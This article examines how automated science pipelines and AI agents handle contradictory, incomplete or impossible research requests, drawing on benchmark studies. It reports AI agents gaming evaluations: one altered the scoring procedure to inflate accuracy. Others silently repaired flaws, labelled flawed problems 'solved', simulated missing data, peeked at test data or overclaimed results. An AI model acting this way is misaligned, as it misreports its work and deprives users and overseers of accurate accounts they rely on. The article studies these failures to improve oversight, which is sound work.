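# What happens when automated science pipelines do not flag ill-posed problems

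## What is an ill-posed problem, and what can an automated pipeline do with one?

An ill-posed problem is a task that nobody can answer as stated, because it contradicts itself, leaves out something the answer depends on, or asks for something the data cannot determine. Scientists regularly meet such problems and often notice them partway through the work, when an equation turns out to have no solution or a colleague asks what a number refers to. AI systems now do a good deal of that work, planning experiments, running simulations, analysing data and writing up the results, sometimes with no person involved between the first instruction and the finished report. If that instruction is ill-posed and the system does not flag it, the system can still produce a report that looks complete.

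### Hadamard's conditions and the wider sense

The term comes from mathematics. In 1902 the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard set out three conditions for a well-posed problem: a solution exists, there is only one, and it changes continuously with the data, so that a small enough change in the data makes only a small change in the solution. A problem that fails any of the three is ill-posed.

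Heat in a metal rod illustrates the condition on continuity. Computing later temperatures from present ones is well-posed because heat flow smooths out bumps, but computing earlier temperatures is ill-posed. Take a rod of length π, in suitable units, with both ends at zero. Over a time t, the heat equation shrinks a ripple of the shape sin(nx) by a factor of e^(n²t), so running the equation backwards multiplies the ripple by the same factor. For n = 5 and t = 1, the factor is e^25, or about 72 billion. A ripple of a millionth of a degree in the present measurements therefore becomes an error of about 72,000 degrees in the computed earlier temperatures. Mathematicians handle this by adding an assumption, for instance that the earlier temperatures varied smoothly along the rod, and solving the new problem instead, which they call regularization. The accuracy of the answer then depends on the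 assumption, so a careful author states it.

Researchers who test AI systems use "ill-posed" more loosely, for scientific requests that need repair before any work can start. The flaw is in the specification, which fully states the task's goal, assumptions, inputs, method constraints and required output. *SCICONVBENCH* (Somasekharan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well language models clarify scientific requests, divides a specification in computational science into nine parts: the objective, the geometry, the governing physics, material properties, boundary conditions, initial conditions, numerical settings, requested outputs and tool settings. It starts from sound specifications and either removes information from one or more parts or introduces a conflict.

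Some requests are contradictory. Suppose a user asks for the drag on a cylinder in flowing water at a Reynolds number of 100, and gives a diameter of 1 cm, a speed of 1 m/s and a kinematic viscosity of 10⁻⁶ m²/s. The Reynolds number is speed times diameter divided by viscosity, which is 10,000 for these values, so no flow satisfies the request.

A request to simulate flow past a cylinder would be incomplete if the user gave neither the Reynolds number nor the values needed to calculate it. Below a Reynolds number of about 47, the wake behind the cylinder is steady. Somewhat above that, the cylinder sheds vortices from alternate sides, and in the thousands the wake is turbulent. Somasekharan and colleagues use this flow to show how an agent that does not ask for the missing information can simulate a plausible regime unrelated to the user's problem.

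A problem is under-constrained when its data fit many different answers equally well. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) describe giving the AI data-analysis system of the same name measurements of small molecules in the brains of cooled mice. They asked it which metabolic changes might explain why cooling protects the brain. Kosmos concluded that the brain was recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, rather than making new ones. But the data included only steady-state levels, and the same level can result from fast production and consumption or from slow production and consumption. Mitchener and colleagues point out that the conclusion about new synthesis therefore cannot be definitive.

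### From question to report

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as code, databases, simulators or laboratory equipment. A pipeline is a chain of research steps in which each step uses the output of earlier ones. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) presents The AI Scientist, a system that covers the usual sequence of coming up with an idea, searching the literature, planning and running experiments, analysing the results, writing the manuscript and reviewing it.

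Its successor, from the company Sakana AI, shows the handoffs between stages in more detail. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes how a researcher writes a short brief and a design agent turns it into an experimental design, with a method, a computing budget and rules for scoring the results. A second agent reviews the design and "repairs any issues". A third writes the runnable specification: a starting program, a program that scores candidate solutions, and a contract that later agents must follow. Automated tests run these programs, and another model judges whether they are faithful to the scientific aim. Several agents then work in parallel, each proposing and testing a hypothesis. Further agents remove parts of the winning solution one at a time to see which ones matter. A writing agent drafts the paper, and an auditing agent compares its claims with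 the stored results.

Simpler arrangements also work. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) gave an ordinary coding agent a document of instructions and one or two sentences about the research area. The agent wrote 15 to 17 candidate questions per run, had another model critique the best five, chose one, did the study on a laptop and wrote the paper. A model from a different family then reviewed the draft, and the agent revised it. All five runs finished without research advice from anyone, and the first drafts took 6.5 to 11.7 hours of active work. Pipelines are also used in physical laboratories. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes how researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden connected language models and automated reasoning to a robot called Eve. The combined system proposes experiments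 on brewer's yeast, evaluates the outcomes and refines its hypotheses.

People still choose what to study. Fujimura notes that in earlier demonstrations a person set the research area and picked which outputs to show. In his own runs, a person still set the area but did not select the outputs. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, automated about as much. They gave groups of agents a scope, papers and tools but no scientific ideas, and got back so many notes, drafts and proofs that they expect a full review to take them months. Ross King, who leads the work on Eve, says the human role is to set priorities, interpret the wider significance of results and provide ethical oversight. Guo, Di and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Autonomous scientific discovery*, expect people to stay central to framing problems and judging results.

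People also write many of the specifications. Sakana's drafting agents can handle a simple task from a brief, but Lange and colleagues report that the agents may fail on larger ones. The team prepared the five tasks in its main evaluation by hand. People also check work that will carry their names. Before Lange and colleagues submitted a paper from an early version of the system to a conference, they compared the code with the hypotheses, removed citations that did not support the text, and changed a claim that one method "significantly exceeds" another to say that the two perform comparably. A stage like this, where work stops until a person or an independent test approves it, is called a checkpoint.

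A specification usually has more than one author. A person writes a few sentences and agents fill in the rest, down to the numerical settings, so the flaw can come from the person or the agents.

### Four responses to a flawed specification

An agent that receives the contradictory cylinder request can do four things with it.

| Response | What the agent does | What the reader of the final report sees |
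|---|---|---|
| Flag it | Points out that the stated values give a Reynolds number of 10,000, and asks which figure to change | A question, or a report that opens with the conflict and gives no drag figure |
| Repair it openly | Lowers the speed to 1 cm/s, which gives 100, and records the change | A drag figure with a condition attached: it holds for 1 cm/s, and the request was for 1 m/s |
| Repair it silently | Lowers the speed to 1 cm/s and does not mention it | A clean drag figure. The speed may stand in a list of settings, but with nothing to mark it as the agent's choice |
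| Carry it out as written | Enters 1 m/s in the simulator and copies "Reynolds number 100" into the text | A clean drag figure for a turbulent flow, under the label of a much gentler one |

Flagging a defect means telling the user or the next step, before or with the result, that the specification has one. An open repair includes a flag, but the agent chooses the fix itself. A silent repair fixes or fills in a flawed specification without telling anyone. If the guess behind it is wrong, it causes a silent failure, which is a wrong or meaningless result with no error message or warning. Carrying out the flawed request as written tends to cause a silent failure too, unless the software crashes and so alerts someone.

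*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that search for information and write long reports, uses a similar scheme with three classes: the agent asks the user a question, states an assumption and proceeds, or shows no sign of having recognised any ambiguity. The last class includes both silent repair and literal execution. Combining them is reasonable when a judge sees only the query and the response, because the two can look identical. With a log of the agent's actions, the judge could tell them apart.

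Lange and colleagues ran into both in a single task. They asked agents to improve the training procedure of a model that solves mathematics problems, but the prompt did not say that the scoring method had to stay fixed. In two of three runs, one agent changed the scoring as well. For example, it let the model answer each problem several times and submit the most common answer, while the baseline allowed only one attempt. This raised the reported accuracy without improving the training. Another agent followed the prompt's wording so strictly that it never tuned its settings after changing the algorithm, which limited its progress. No automated check flagged the altered programs, and the researchers found them only in a manual audit. Neither departure from what they wanted was visible in the reported numbers.

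### Why a correct silent repair is still a problem

Somasekharan and colleagues found that silent repairs are frequent in leading models, and they score them separately from other successes. Each test case gets three yes-or-no marks: whether the final specification resolves every planted flaw (R), whether it keeps the user's intended task (I), and whether the model explicitly clarified every flaw with the user (G). Their silent resolution rate is the share of cases with R = 1, I = 1 and G = 0. Scoring based only on the final specification would count those cases as full successes. *PersonaScienceBench* (2026), which adapts the same cases for simulated researchers with different personas, also separates silent repairs from other successes.

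The cylinder example shows why. The user may have typed metres for centimetres, in which case the silent repair to 1 cm/s gives the answer they wanted. Or they may have a real tank in which the water moves at 1 m/s, and have copied the Reynolds number from the wrong page of their notes. The repair then gives a useless answer, but the report is identical. Only the user can tell which mistake they made, and they have been given no reason to check. One sentence about the change in the report would have let them settle it in seconds.

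An unflagged guess still causes problems even when it is right. Another team that follows the original request exactly will simulate a turbulent flow and be unable to explain why its results differ from the pipeline's. The user still has the faulty request and may send it again with the next forty cylinders. Later steps in the pipeline use the speed as if it were settled.

No agent can announce every choice it makes. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) sorts the unstated assumptions in AI-written code alone into six kinds, including data formats, error handling and security. A reader who gets two hundred notes with every result will stop reading them, and flags on sound specifications take attention away from real problems. A sensible rule is to mention a choice only if another reasonable choice would have changed the answer. Under this rule, an agent would report a choice that changed the speed by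 a factor of 100, but not the name it gave an output file.

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines a request as underspecified only when the request and the available context together fail to determine what the user wants done. If the laboratory's standing notes give the speed of the water in the tank, an agent that looks it up there is not guessing.

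Testing the finished product is a poor substitute for stating the assumptions behind it. *AssumptionMiner* uses the term "passing-but-wrong code" for programs that pass every test but rest on a wrong guess about what the user meant. It has the model list its assumptions along with the code, so that the user can reverse one and regenerate only the parts that depend on it.

### Flawed tasks, faulty steps and deception

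A step error is a mistake in carrying out one step of a task, such as dropping a minus sign or reading the wrong column of a table, rather than a flaw in the task itself. If the result would still be wrong or meaningless with every step done perfectly, the fault is in the task's specification. Kasirzadeh reports in *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents* that two automated research systems showed signs of peeking at test data during their experiments. That is a step error because a sound task done properly would not involve it.

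Either kind of fault can cause a silent failure, but different checks catch them. A second, independent attempt at the same task has a good chance of exposing a slip in the first, but it will reproduce a flaw in the specification. In Fujimura's five runs, the reviewing model recomputed every first draft and got the reported numbers, yet its main criticisms were about what the numbers meant. Correct arithmetic could not have fixed the problems in two of the studies. One, on Swiss crops, used the same database of farmers' declarations both as the truth and as the source of the labels for auditing that database. In the other, on weather forecasts, much of the result followed from mathematical properties of a set of 50 forecasts.

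When agents write specifications for other agents, whether a mistake counts as a step error or an ill-posed problem depends on which agent's task is being considered. A design agent that sets the wrong boundary condition has made a step error in its own task, but every agent after it receives a flawed specification.

An agent can silently repair an ill-posed problem without intending to deceive anyone. It can fill a gap with a typical value, as it fills hundreds of harmless gaps, and move on to the next step. Deliberate deception requires a system to act in order to make someone believe something false, and is a separate subject with its own experiments and remedies.

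## How often do AI systems flag a flawed scientific request before they start?

How often a model flags a flawed request depends on the model, the kind of flaw, and whether someone has told it to look for flaws. When told to look, the best models in a 2026 test of scientific requests flagged most contradictions but only about half of the omissions. Without that instruction, some of the newest models reject every impossible problem in a mechanics test, while several slightly older ones accept most of them. Agents that carry out computing tasks with nobody available to answer questions seldom ask any.

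### Planting flaws in sound specifications

The most detailed figures for science come from SCICONVBENCH, a test by Somasekharan and colleagues with 1,142 cases in fluid mechanics, solid mechanics, materials science and partial differential equations. They took sound tasks from textbooks, earlier benchmarks and simulation software, and altered each one by hand. In 570 cases they deleted something a responsible assistant would ask about, such as a boundary condition or a solver setting. In the other 572 they inserted a conflict. A single case can contain up to ten planted flaws, each labelled with which of the specification's nine parts it affects.

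Experts who had not written a case checked that its flaw mattered scientifically and had a clear resolution. After trial runs, the team dropped cases that were trivial, too vague to resolve, or easy for every model. The scores therefore measure how models handle fairly difficult flaws, and a model would probably do better on typical careless requests.

The model under test receives the damaged request and may ask one question per turn. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, plays the user and answers only from the original specification. If the specification does not cover a question, Sonnet tells the model under test to make a reasonable assumption. The limit is 11 turns, enough for ten questions and a final specification. Nobody runs the simulation afterwards, because the test measures only whether the model has understood the task.

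A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then gives each case the three marks described earlier, for resolution (R), intent (I) and grounding in the conversation (G). The final resolution rate is the share of cases with R = 1 and I = 1, regardless of G. The conversation-grounded resolution rate also requires G = 1, and the silent resolution rate is the difference between the two.

A model can ask many questions and still score G = 0. One request was for steady heat conduction in a slab "with no time dependence", but it supplied the equation for temperatures that change over time. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked for the slab's length and the temperature at each end, then wrote a sound specification without the time term, but never told the user that the request contradicted itself. The same model did better with a request to apply Bernoulli's equation across a hydraulic jump, the abrupt rise where fast, shallow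 water becomes slow and deep. Bernoulli's equation assumes that the water loses no energy, but a jump dissipates much of it. The model pointed this out in its first question, and the simulated user switched to the momentum equation.

### What the models raised

The table gives the conversation-grounded rate, in per cent, for three of the five models that Somasekharan and colleagues tested.

| Domain | Missing information: GPT-5.2 | Missing information: Gemini 2.5 Pro | Missing information: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Contradictions: GPT-5.2 | Contradictions: Gemini 2.5 Pro | Contradictions: Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
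|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid mechanics | 28.5 | 13.9 | 25.2 | 51.0 | 65.2 | 46.5 |
| Solid mechanics | 38.2 | 27.6 | 43.4 | 72.4 | 91.8 | 59.4 |
| Materials science | 66.2 | 52.3 | 48.5 | 47.1 | 61.5 | 52.3 |
| Differential equations | 72.1 | 63.9 | 14.8 | 42.5 | 86.3 | 0.0 |

The paper's headline scores are 52.7% for GPT-5.2 on missing information and 82.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on contradictions. The abstract mistakenly attributes the 52.7% to fluid mechanics. The discussion gives 29.8% as the best score in fluid mechanics, close to the 28.5% in the table, and uses 52.7% as GPT-5.2's overall score. The four domain scores do not quite reproduce either headline figure. They average 51% for GPT-5.2 on missing information and 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on contradictions. Weighting every case equally gives about 46% and 75%.

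On all of these versions, models find it harder to notice missing information in a request than a contradiction between two of its statements. Scientific gaps also seem harder than everyday ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro resolved 86.1% of a set of ambiguous general questions under the same protocol, far above its scores for missing scientific information. Models did worst on numerical settings. GPT-5.2 raised and resolved 17.3% of the missing solver and numerical choices, against 55.0% of the missing details of geometry. This may be partly because simulation software has defaults for many numerical choices, so the work can continue even when the request omits them.

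Silent repair was more common for contradictions than for missing information. On average, the final rate exceeded the grounded rate by 14.7 percentage points for contradictions and 8.2 points for missing information. A contradictory request often contains both the right value and the wrong one, so a model can pick one and continue without mentioning the conflict. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, silently repaired 30.0% of the contradictions in solid mechanics and openly repaired 25.3%.

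The most extreme result is from Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 73 contradictory differential-equation problems. It wrote a correct specification for 31.5% of them but did not raise the contradiction in any. The same model raised and resolved about half of the contradictions in each of the other domains, and on this batch it also scored zero for consistency with the earlier dialogue. Something peculiar to the batch may have kept it from asking questions, so the result may not reflect how it usually behaves.

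The judge model is another source of error. A human expert independently marked 80 of the dialogues and agreed with the judge in 87.5% of cases on whether the final specification resolved the flaws, but in only 71.2% on whether the tested model had raised them. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little. GPT-5.2's gap between fluid mechanics and differential equations is too large for judge error to explain.

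### Taking away the instruction to look

All of these scores come from models that were told to find defects. Somasekharan and colleagues prompted them to act as expert requirements analysts, identify missing details, check for contradictions and not blindly accept an impossible request. They also ran a control without this guidance, but only for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

For requests with contradictions, the guidance raised the grounded rate by 18 points in fluid mechanics and 11 in materials science, with smaller gains in the other two domains. Without those gains, the scores in the table would be about 47% for fluid mechanics and 50% for materials science. For requests with missing information, the guidance helped in fluid mechanics, but the control did about as well or better in the other three domains. Guidance therefore seems to help most when a request contains a definite contradiction.

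The control is the closer match to a pipeline, but it probably still overstates how often the same model would flag problems in one. Its prompt instructed the model to ask whatever it would naturally ask before starting, and not to carry out the task. An agent in a pipeline is instructed to do the work and may have no user to ask.

### Newer models and impossible problems

The models in SCICONVBENCH are also old by now. GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from February 2026. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved*, tested 14 models available at the end of September 2026. The models received no warning and could not ask a user questions.

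The test used 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair was sound, and the other changed one value or assumption to make the situation physically impossible, such as a beam carrying more than the load that would collapse it. Two independent numerical methods confirmed the answers to the sound problems and the impossibility of the others. Models had to end each reply with "solved" or "cannot solve". A model counted as rejecting a problem if it chose "cannot solve" or did not give a required answer.

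Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol rejected all 30 impossible problems. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rejected 28, Claude Fable 5.1 rejected 27 and Claude Opus 5 rejected 23. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected only 7, Claude Sonnet 5 rejected 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected 2. Skill at mechanics explains only part of these differences. GPT-5.5 solved 16 of 25 separate sound problems and rejected 28 of the impossible ones, while Opus 4.8 solved 19 and rejected 7.

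One pair of problems describes a loaded beam on a bed that can push up on it but cannot pull it down. The loads lift the beam's left end by 3.49 mm, but the flawed version includes a gauge reading of 2.84 mm downward. GPT-6-Astra rejected the problem because of this conflict. Fable 5.1 pointed out the conflict, then solved the problem without the gauge reading and marked it "solved". Sonnet 5 took the reading as proof that the left end had stayed in contact with the bed.

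Fable 5.1's reply is typical of the better models' failures. Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 failed to reject 12 problems between them. In 11 of those replies, the model pointed out the flaw and worked through a repaired version, but gave the original problem the status "solved". A person who read the whole reply would see the repair, but a pipeline that read only the status would lose its own agent's warning. In five of the 11, the repair appeared only in the prose, so even software that read the full structured answer would miss it.

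These three models did worse on other flaws. Yang and Wang also tested them on 20 standard textbook problems with defects that included missing data and false premises. The models failed to reject the problem in 23 of 60 replies, and 12 of those 23 did not state the flaw.

A single run also does not reliably predict what a model will do next time. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 impossible problems in three runs. About a day later, with the same prompts and the same reported version, it rejected 12. Yang and Wang could not tell whether the model behind the service had changed or whether its behaviour varies that much. They also chose the problem families partly because Sonnet 5 did badly on them, which biases any comparison against that model. The models had no tools, so the results may not hold for an agent that can run a solver and see the calculation fail.

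### Agents with tools and nobody to ask

A request can also be sound but impossible with the available tools. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, built 1,036 tasks of this kind. They ran three models on existing tool-use tasks, such as changing an airline booking, then removed the tools that every successful run had used. Human reviewers checked 283 of the altered tasks and confirmed that 94.7% were infeasible. The tasks are not scientific, but a scientific pipeline faces a similar problem when its specification calls for a database or instrument it cannot access.

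Each of the nine models had explicit instructions to judge first whether its tools were sufficient and, if not, to reply with "STOP" and name what was missing. The instructions also forbade it to fill the gap from its own knowledge. GPT-5.5 did best but still wrongly continued on 23.5% of the tasks, while Qwen3.5-9B did worst, at 73.9%. Cheng and colleagues read 100 cases in which an agent had answered anyway, and in 91 of them it had not called any of the required tools.

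When one model planned the task and another executed the plan, the share of wrong continuations fell to between 2.6% and 19.6%, depending mostly on the planner. A planner has to list what the task requires before execution begins, which reveals a missing tool. But Cheng and colleagues tested these pairs only on infeasible tasks. A pair that stopped on every task would have scored 0%, so the low figures may partly reflect excessive caution.

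Unattended agents usually proceed with a vague request without asking for clarification. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted 48 computing tasks, such as setting directory permissions or transcribing audio, and wrote six flawed versions of each, in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. The agents could ask questions but never received a reply. The researchers ran five models in each of four harnesses, the software that gives a model its context and tools and carries out its actions. Agents asked for clarification in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs on flawed tasks in three of the harnesses, and in 26.6% in the fourth. These figures exclude agents that stated an assumption without asking a question, so they understate how often agents flagged a problem in any form.

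Agents completed 77.0% of tasks with full instructions but only 13.8% when the goal was missing. When a constraint was missing, they completed 77.5%, so the completion rate did not reveal the omission, but every completed run broke the constraint. The agents can't be blamed for breaking a rule they were never given. Still, a missing rule about which data an analysis may use would be just as hard to spot from a finished report.

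*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a study of vague instructions for managing computer systems, also found that the harness affected how often a model asked questions. One model asked a question in 31.8% of runs under its developer's own harness and in 10.5% under another. When the model held back under the second harness, it tended to rehearse the action without executing it, and did not tell the user why.

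Agents can also flag a gap by stating what they have assumed. In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared 18 models on 86 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip, and found that most GPT and Claude models did this. Models from Google and the Qwen family more often filled gaps without saying so. When a user's requirements conflicted, Google's models were especially likely to break or change one of them without making that clear. In SCICONVBENCH, by contrast, a Google model did best on contradictions. The model versions and tasks differ, but some of the difference may be because SCICONVBENCH explicitly told models to look for contradictions.

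It is harder to establish how often agents flag flaws in the requests that scientists really send. In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) had nine models carry out 178 opening messages from users of a commercial scientific agent, many of them underspecified, with no chance to follow up. They did not measure how often the models flagged flaws. The nearest measure is overclaiming, which the judge models found in 31.4% of their assessments, more than any other fault. Much of this overclaiming has nothing to do with ill-posed requests. But on identical requests the rate was below 10% for two of the models and above 44% for two others, so how often a report claims more than the work supports depends heavily on which model the user chooses.

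### Why models finish instead of questioning

Part of the explanation is how developers reward answers during training. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or an objection earns 0. If an answer has probability p of being correct, answering earns p points on average, so it scores higher than objecting whenever p is above 0. If an objection earns r points instead, answering scores higher only when p is greater than r. An unanswerable problem has no correct answer, so any positive r would favour objecting. But if every training problem has an answer, training includes no cases where objecting is right.

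Training experiments fit this account. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) found that standard reinforcement finetuning, which adjusts a model using rewards for its answers, made models more likely to confidently answer unanswerable mathematics problems. Making 10% of the training data unanswerable problems helped models recognise them with little loss of accuracy, but raising the share to 50% could lower scores on answerable problems. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested giving models a reward for replying "I don't know". A moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, especially in larger models.

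Larger models are not always better at stopping when a request is flawed. Cheng and colleagues found that larger Qwen3.5 models wrongly continued less often than smaller ones, but the largest Llama 3.1 model did so more often than the middle-sized one. The largest Llama model kept offering partial answers and alternatives where the middle-sized one refused. The researchers suggest that its training rewarded sustained engagement over refusal. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the model's behaviour and did not test the training.

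The wording of a task can matter as much as the model's training. Yang and Wang reran four Claude models with a different answer form, which replaced the status "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. The prompt did not tell the models to check the problem.

| Model | Impossible problems rejected with "cannot solve" | Impossible problems rejected with "flawed" | Sound problems solved, first form → second form |
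|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 28 → 30 of 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 24 → 19 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 → 25 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 11 → 7 of 16 |

Opus 4.8 had mostly failed to mention the flaws under the first form, so the second form may have prompted it to check for them as well as giving it somewhere to report them. Keeping the first form but adding an explicit instruction to check worked about as well. On a smaller set of problems, each change on its own produced 43 rejections out of 45 across five Claude models. However, three of the four models in the table solved fewer of the sound problems with the second form. The models were clearly able to recognise these flaws, and much of the difference in rates came from whether the form had a place to report them.

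## How does one unflagged flaw spread through the later steps?

A flaw in the specification can spread without any further mistakes. Each later step works correctly on what it receives, so making the steps more accurate or repeating the whole run does not remove the flaw. A later step could still detect it, but programs accept any valid input, warnings get lost between steps, and agents rarely reconsider earlier choices.

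### A model of a ten-step pipeline

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how often a pipeline produces a valid result. Let q be the probability that the specification has a flaw, d the probability that the pipeline detects a flaw if there is one, and eᵢ the probability of a step error at step i. An undetected flaw is present with probability q(1 − d). A valid result needs a specification without such a flaw and no step errors, so

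P(valid) = [1 − q(1 − d)] × ∏(1 − eᵢ)

where ∏ means multiplying the terms for all the steps together.

Suppose one specification in ten is flawed and the pipeline detects 30% of flaws. The first figure is only illustrative, but the second is close to the best score for missing information in fluid mechanics in SCICONVBENCH. The chance of an undetected flaw, q(1 − d), is then 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, so the first factor is 0.93. With ten steps that are each 99% accurate, the second factor is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904, and the chance of a valid result is about 0.84. That chance rises to about 0.92 if each step is 99.9% accurate, and to only 0.93 if every step is perfect.

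| Share of flaws detected | Steps 99% accurate | Steps 99.9% accurate | Perfect steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 30% | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 80% | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

As the steps become more accurate, undetected flaws account for more of the remaining failures. If 30% of flaws are detected, undetected flaws are present in 44% of invalid results when steps are 99% accurate and in 88% when steps are 99.9% accurate. At 99.9% accuracy, perfecting the steps would lower the rate of invalid results by less than one percentage point, while raising detection from 30% to 80% would lower it by about five.

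### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that someone fixes every flaw the pipeline detects. This is optimistic, because in Yang and Wang's test Claude Fable 5.1 sometimes pointed out a flaw and still marked the problem "solved". If only half of the detected flaws get fixed, the ceiling falls from 0.93 to 0.915. If the pipeline instead stopped whenever it detected a flaw, it would deliver results for 97% of tasks, and about 93% of those results (0.90/0.97) would rest on a sound specification.

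It also assumes that every undetected flaw ruins the result, although a pipeline sometimes guesses the right repair without flagging the problem. If it guessed right for half of the undetected flaws, the ceiling would rise to 0.965.

Multiplying the step probabilities is exact if each eᵢ is the error rate at step i among runs with a sound specification and no earlier errors. One error may make the next more likely, but this doesn't change the product because a run counts as failed after its first error. Developers more often know an average error rate across many tasks, and errors may cluster in the hard ones. Suppose 90% of tasks never produce a step error and the other 10% have a 10% chance of one at each step. The average error rate is 1% per step, but about 93.5% of ten-step runs finish without an error, compared with 90.4% if errors are spread evenly. Clustering does not change the ceiling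 set by undetected flaws.

A run can succeed despite errors in some steps. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), a study of agents that search for information over many steps, marked errors in 17.4% of segments in failed runs and 6.3% of segments in successful ones. Real pipelines can therefore succeed more often than multiplying their per-step success rates would predict.

The most important assumption is how d combines the chances of noticing the flaw at each step, from first to last. If ten steps each had an independent 30% chance of noticing it, only 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, of flaws would go unnoticed, and the ceiling would be above 0.99. But the steps often share the same specification and underlying model, so if one step misses a flaw, the others are likely to miss it too. Later steps may also see less of the original request than the first.

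### Why a vote does not remove the flaw

A common way to reduce random errors is to run the task several times and take the most frequent answer. If the specification is sound and each of ten steps is 99% accurate, a single run is right with probability p = 0.904. If three runs err independently, the chance that at least two are right is 3p² − 2p³, or 97.4%. With five runs, the chance that at least three are right is 99.2%.

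Every copy of the agent receives the same specification. If the specification has an undetected flaw 7% of the time, the chance of a valid result is 0.91 with three runs and 0.92 with five, and more runs only bring it closer to 0.93. If five agents receive the contradictory cylinder request and carry it out as written, they will all simulate water at 1 m/s. Their answers will agree closely, which a reader may take as evidence that the figure is right.

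The copies may instead repair the request in different ways. Either lowering the speed to 1 cm/s or shrinking the cylinder to 0.1 mm gives a Reynolds number of 100. The drag coefficient is the same for both repairs, but the force per metre of cylinder differs by a factor of 100. Voting would keep the more popular repair and discard the disagreement, which was the only sign that the request had a problem. Comparing the runs is therefore more useful than voting on them, although it can't reveal a flaw that every copy handles the same way.

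Restarting a failed run has a similar limit. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, mostly on questions that require research. They found that returning the agents to their state just before the first fault would have been enough to save 35 of the runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again.

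### Programs accept valid input

A flow simulator can check that the speed is a number and that the geometry has no holes, but it has no information about why the user wants the result. The contradictory cylinder request runs normally because its speed, diameter and viscosity are each valid, and the input file need not include the Reynolds number of 100.

Chemistry software can also accept a wrong input, because chemists often encode a molecule as a line of text, and a wrong line can still describe a real molecule. *DrugCoding* (2026) examined cases in which agents chose the right sequence of tools but supplied the wrong inputs. Three general-purpose agents entered the wrong molecule or pair of molecules in 398 to 494 actions each, compared with 111 for a specialised agent that the paper introduces. In *Crucible* (2026), a test of chemistry agents, the most common error in analysing results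 was to give the right molecular formula but the wrong isomer, a molecule with the same atoms in a different arrangement. A program that checked only the formula or the mass would accept the wrong isomer.

Agents could make up for this by checking whether a result makes scientific sense, but they often check the same things as the software. *SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 combinations of model and harness on 98 tasks based on real research in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol in the Codex harness, averaged 57.38 out of 100. In the failures the researchers examined, agents often checked whether the code ran, the files existed and the format was right, rather than whether the result fitted the evidence.

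In one simulation of quantum dynamics, an agent varied three settings that control numerical accuracy and reported whether the answer had converged. Several of the changes made almost no difference to the answer. Normally this suggests convergence, but Zhang and colleagues suspected that the calculation wasn't responding to those settings properly, which would also leave the answer almost unchanged.

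Another task was to analyze the proteins in a microbial community, which requires raw mass-spectrometry files. The agent found that the files were unavailable, so the task was impossible as stated. It then simulated a quantitative analysis from protein sequences and annotation tables. Any later program that needed a table of protein quantities could have read the simulated results. Zhang and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate types of failure, so the cases do not show how common each type is.

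### Caveats get lost at hand-offs

Each hand-off between programs or agents can drop information about a result's limits, which makes the result less safe to use. The problem starts with the data that agents retrieve. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, audited part of ToolUniverse, a system that connects language models to scientific databases and programs. An agent's request to a database there passes through a wrapper, a small program that translates it, and then through the database's API, its interface for other software. Either can return less than a person would see on the database's website.

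The auditors looked for calls that appeared to succeed but returned incomplete, altered or ambiguous information without warning. An AI agent read the documentation and proposed possible failures, which the researchers turned into concrete requests for a second agent to carry out. Two of the authors reviewed 198 test cases by hand, covering 15 databases and similar resources. They confirmed 91 failures, including 52 that arose in the API and 25 in the wrapper. The most common problem, missing data or fields, occurred 38 times.

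AMPSphere, a database of antimicrobial peptides, shows on its website how likely a peptide is to destroy red blood cells, but its API omits the figure. An agent that ranks peptides through the API therefore gets no warning about the dangerous ones. A cap on the number of results from EMDB, an archive of electron-microscopy data, led to a claim that the list was complete. Singh and colleagues call this silent amplification, in which a harmless limit in one layer becomes a false scientific claim in the next.

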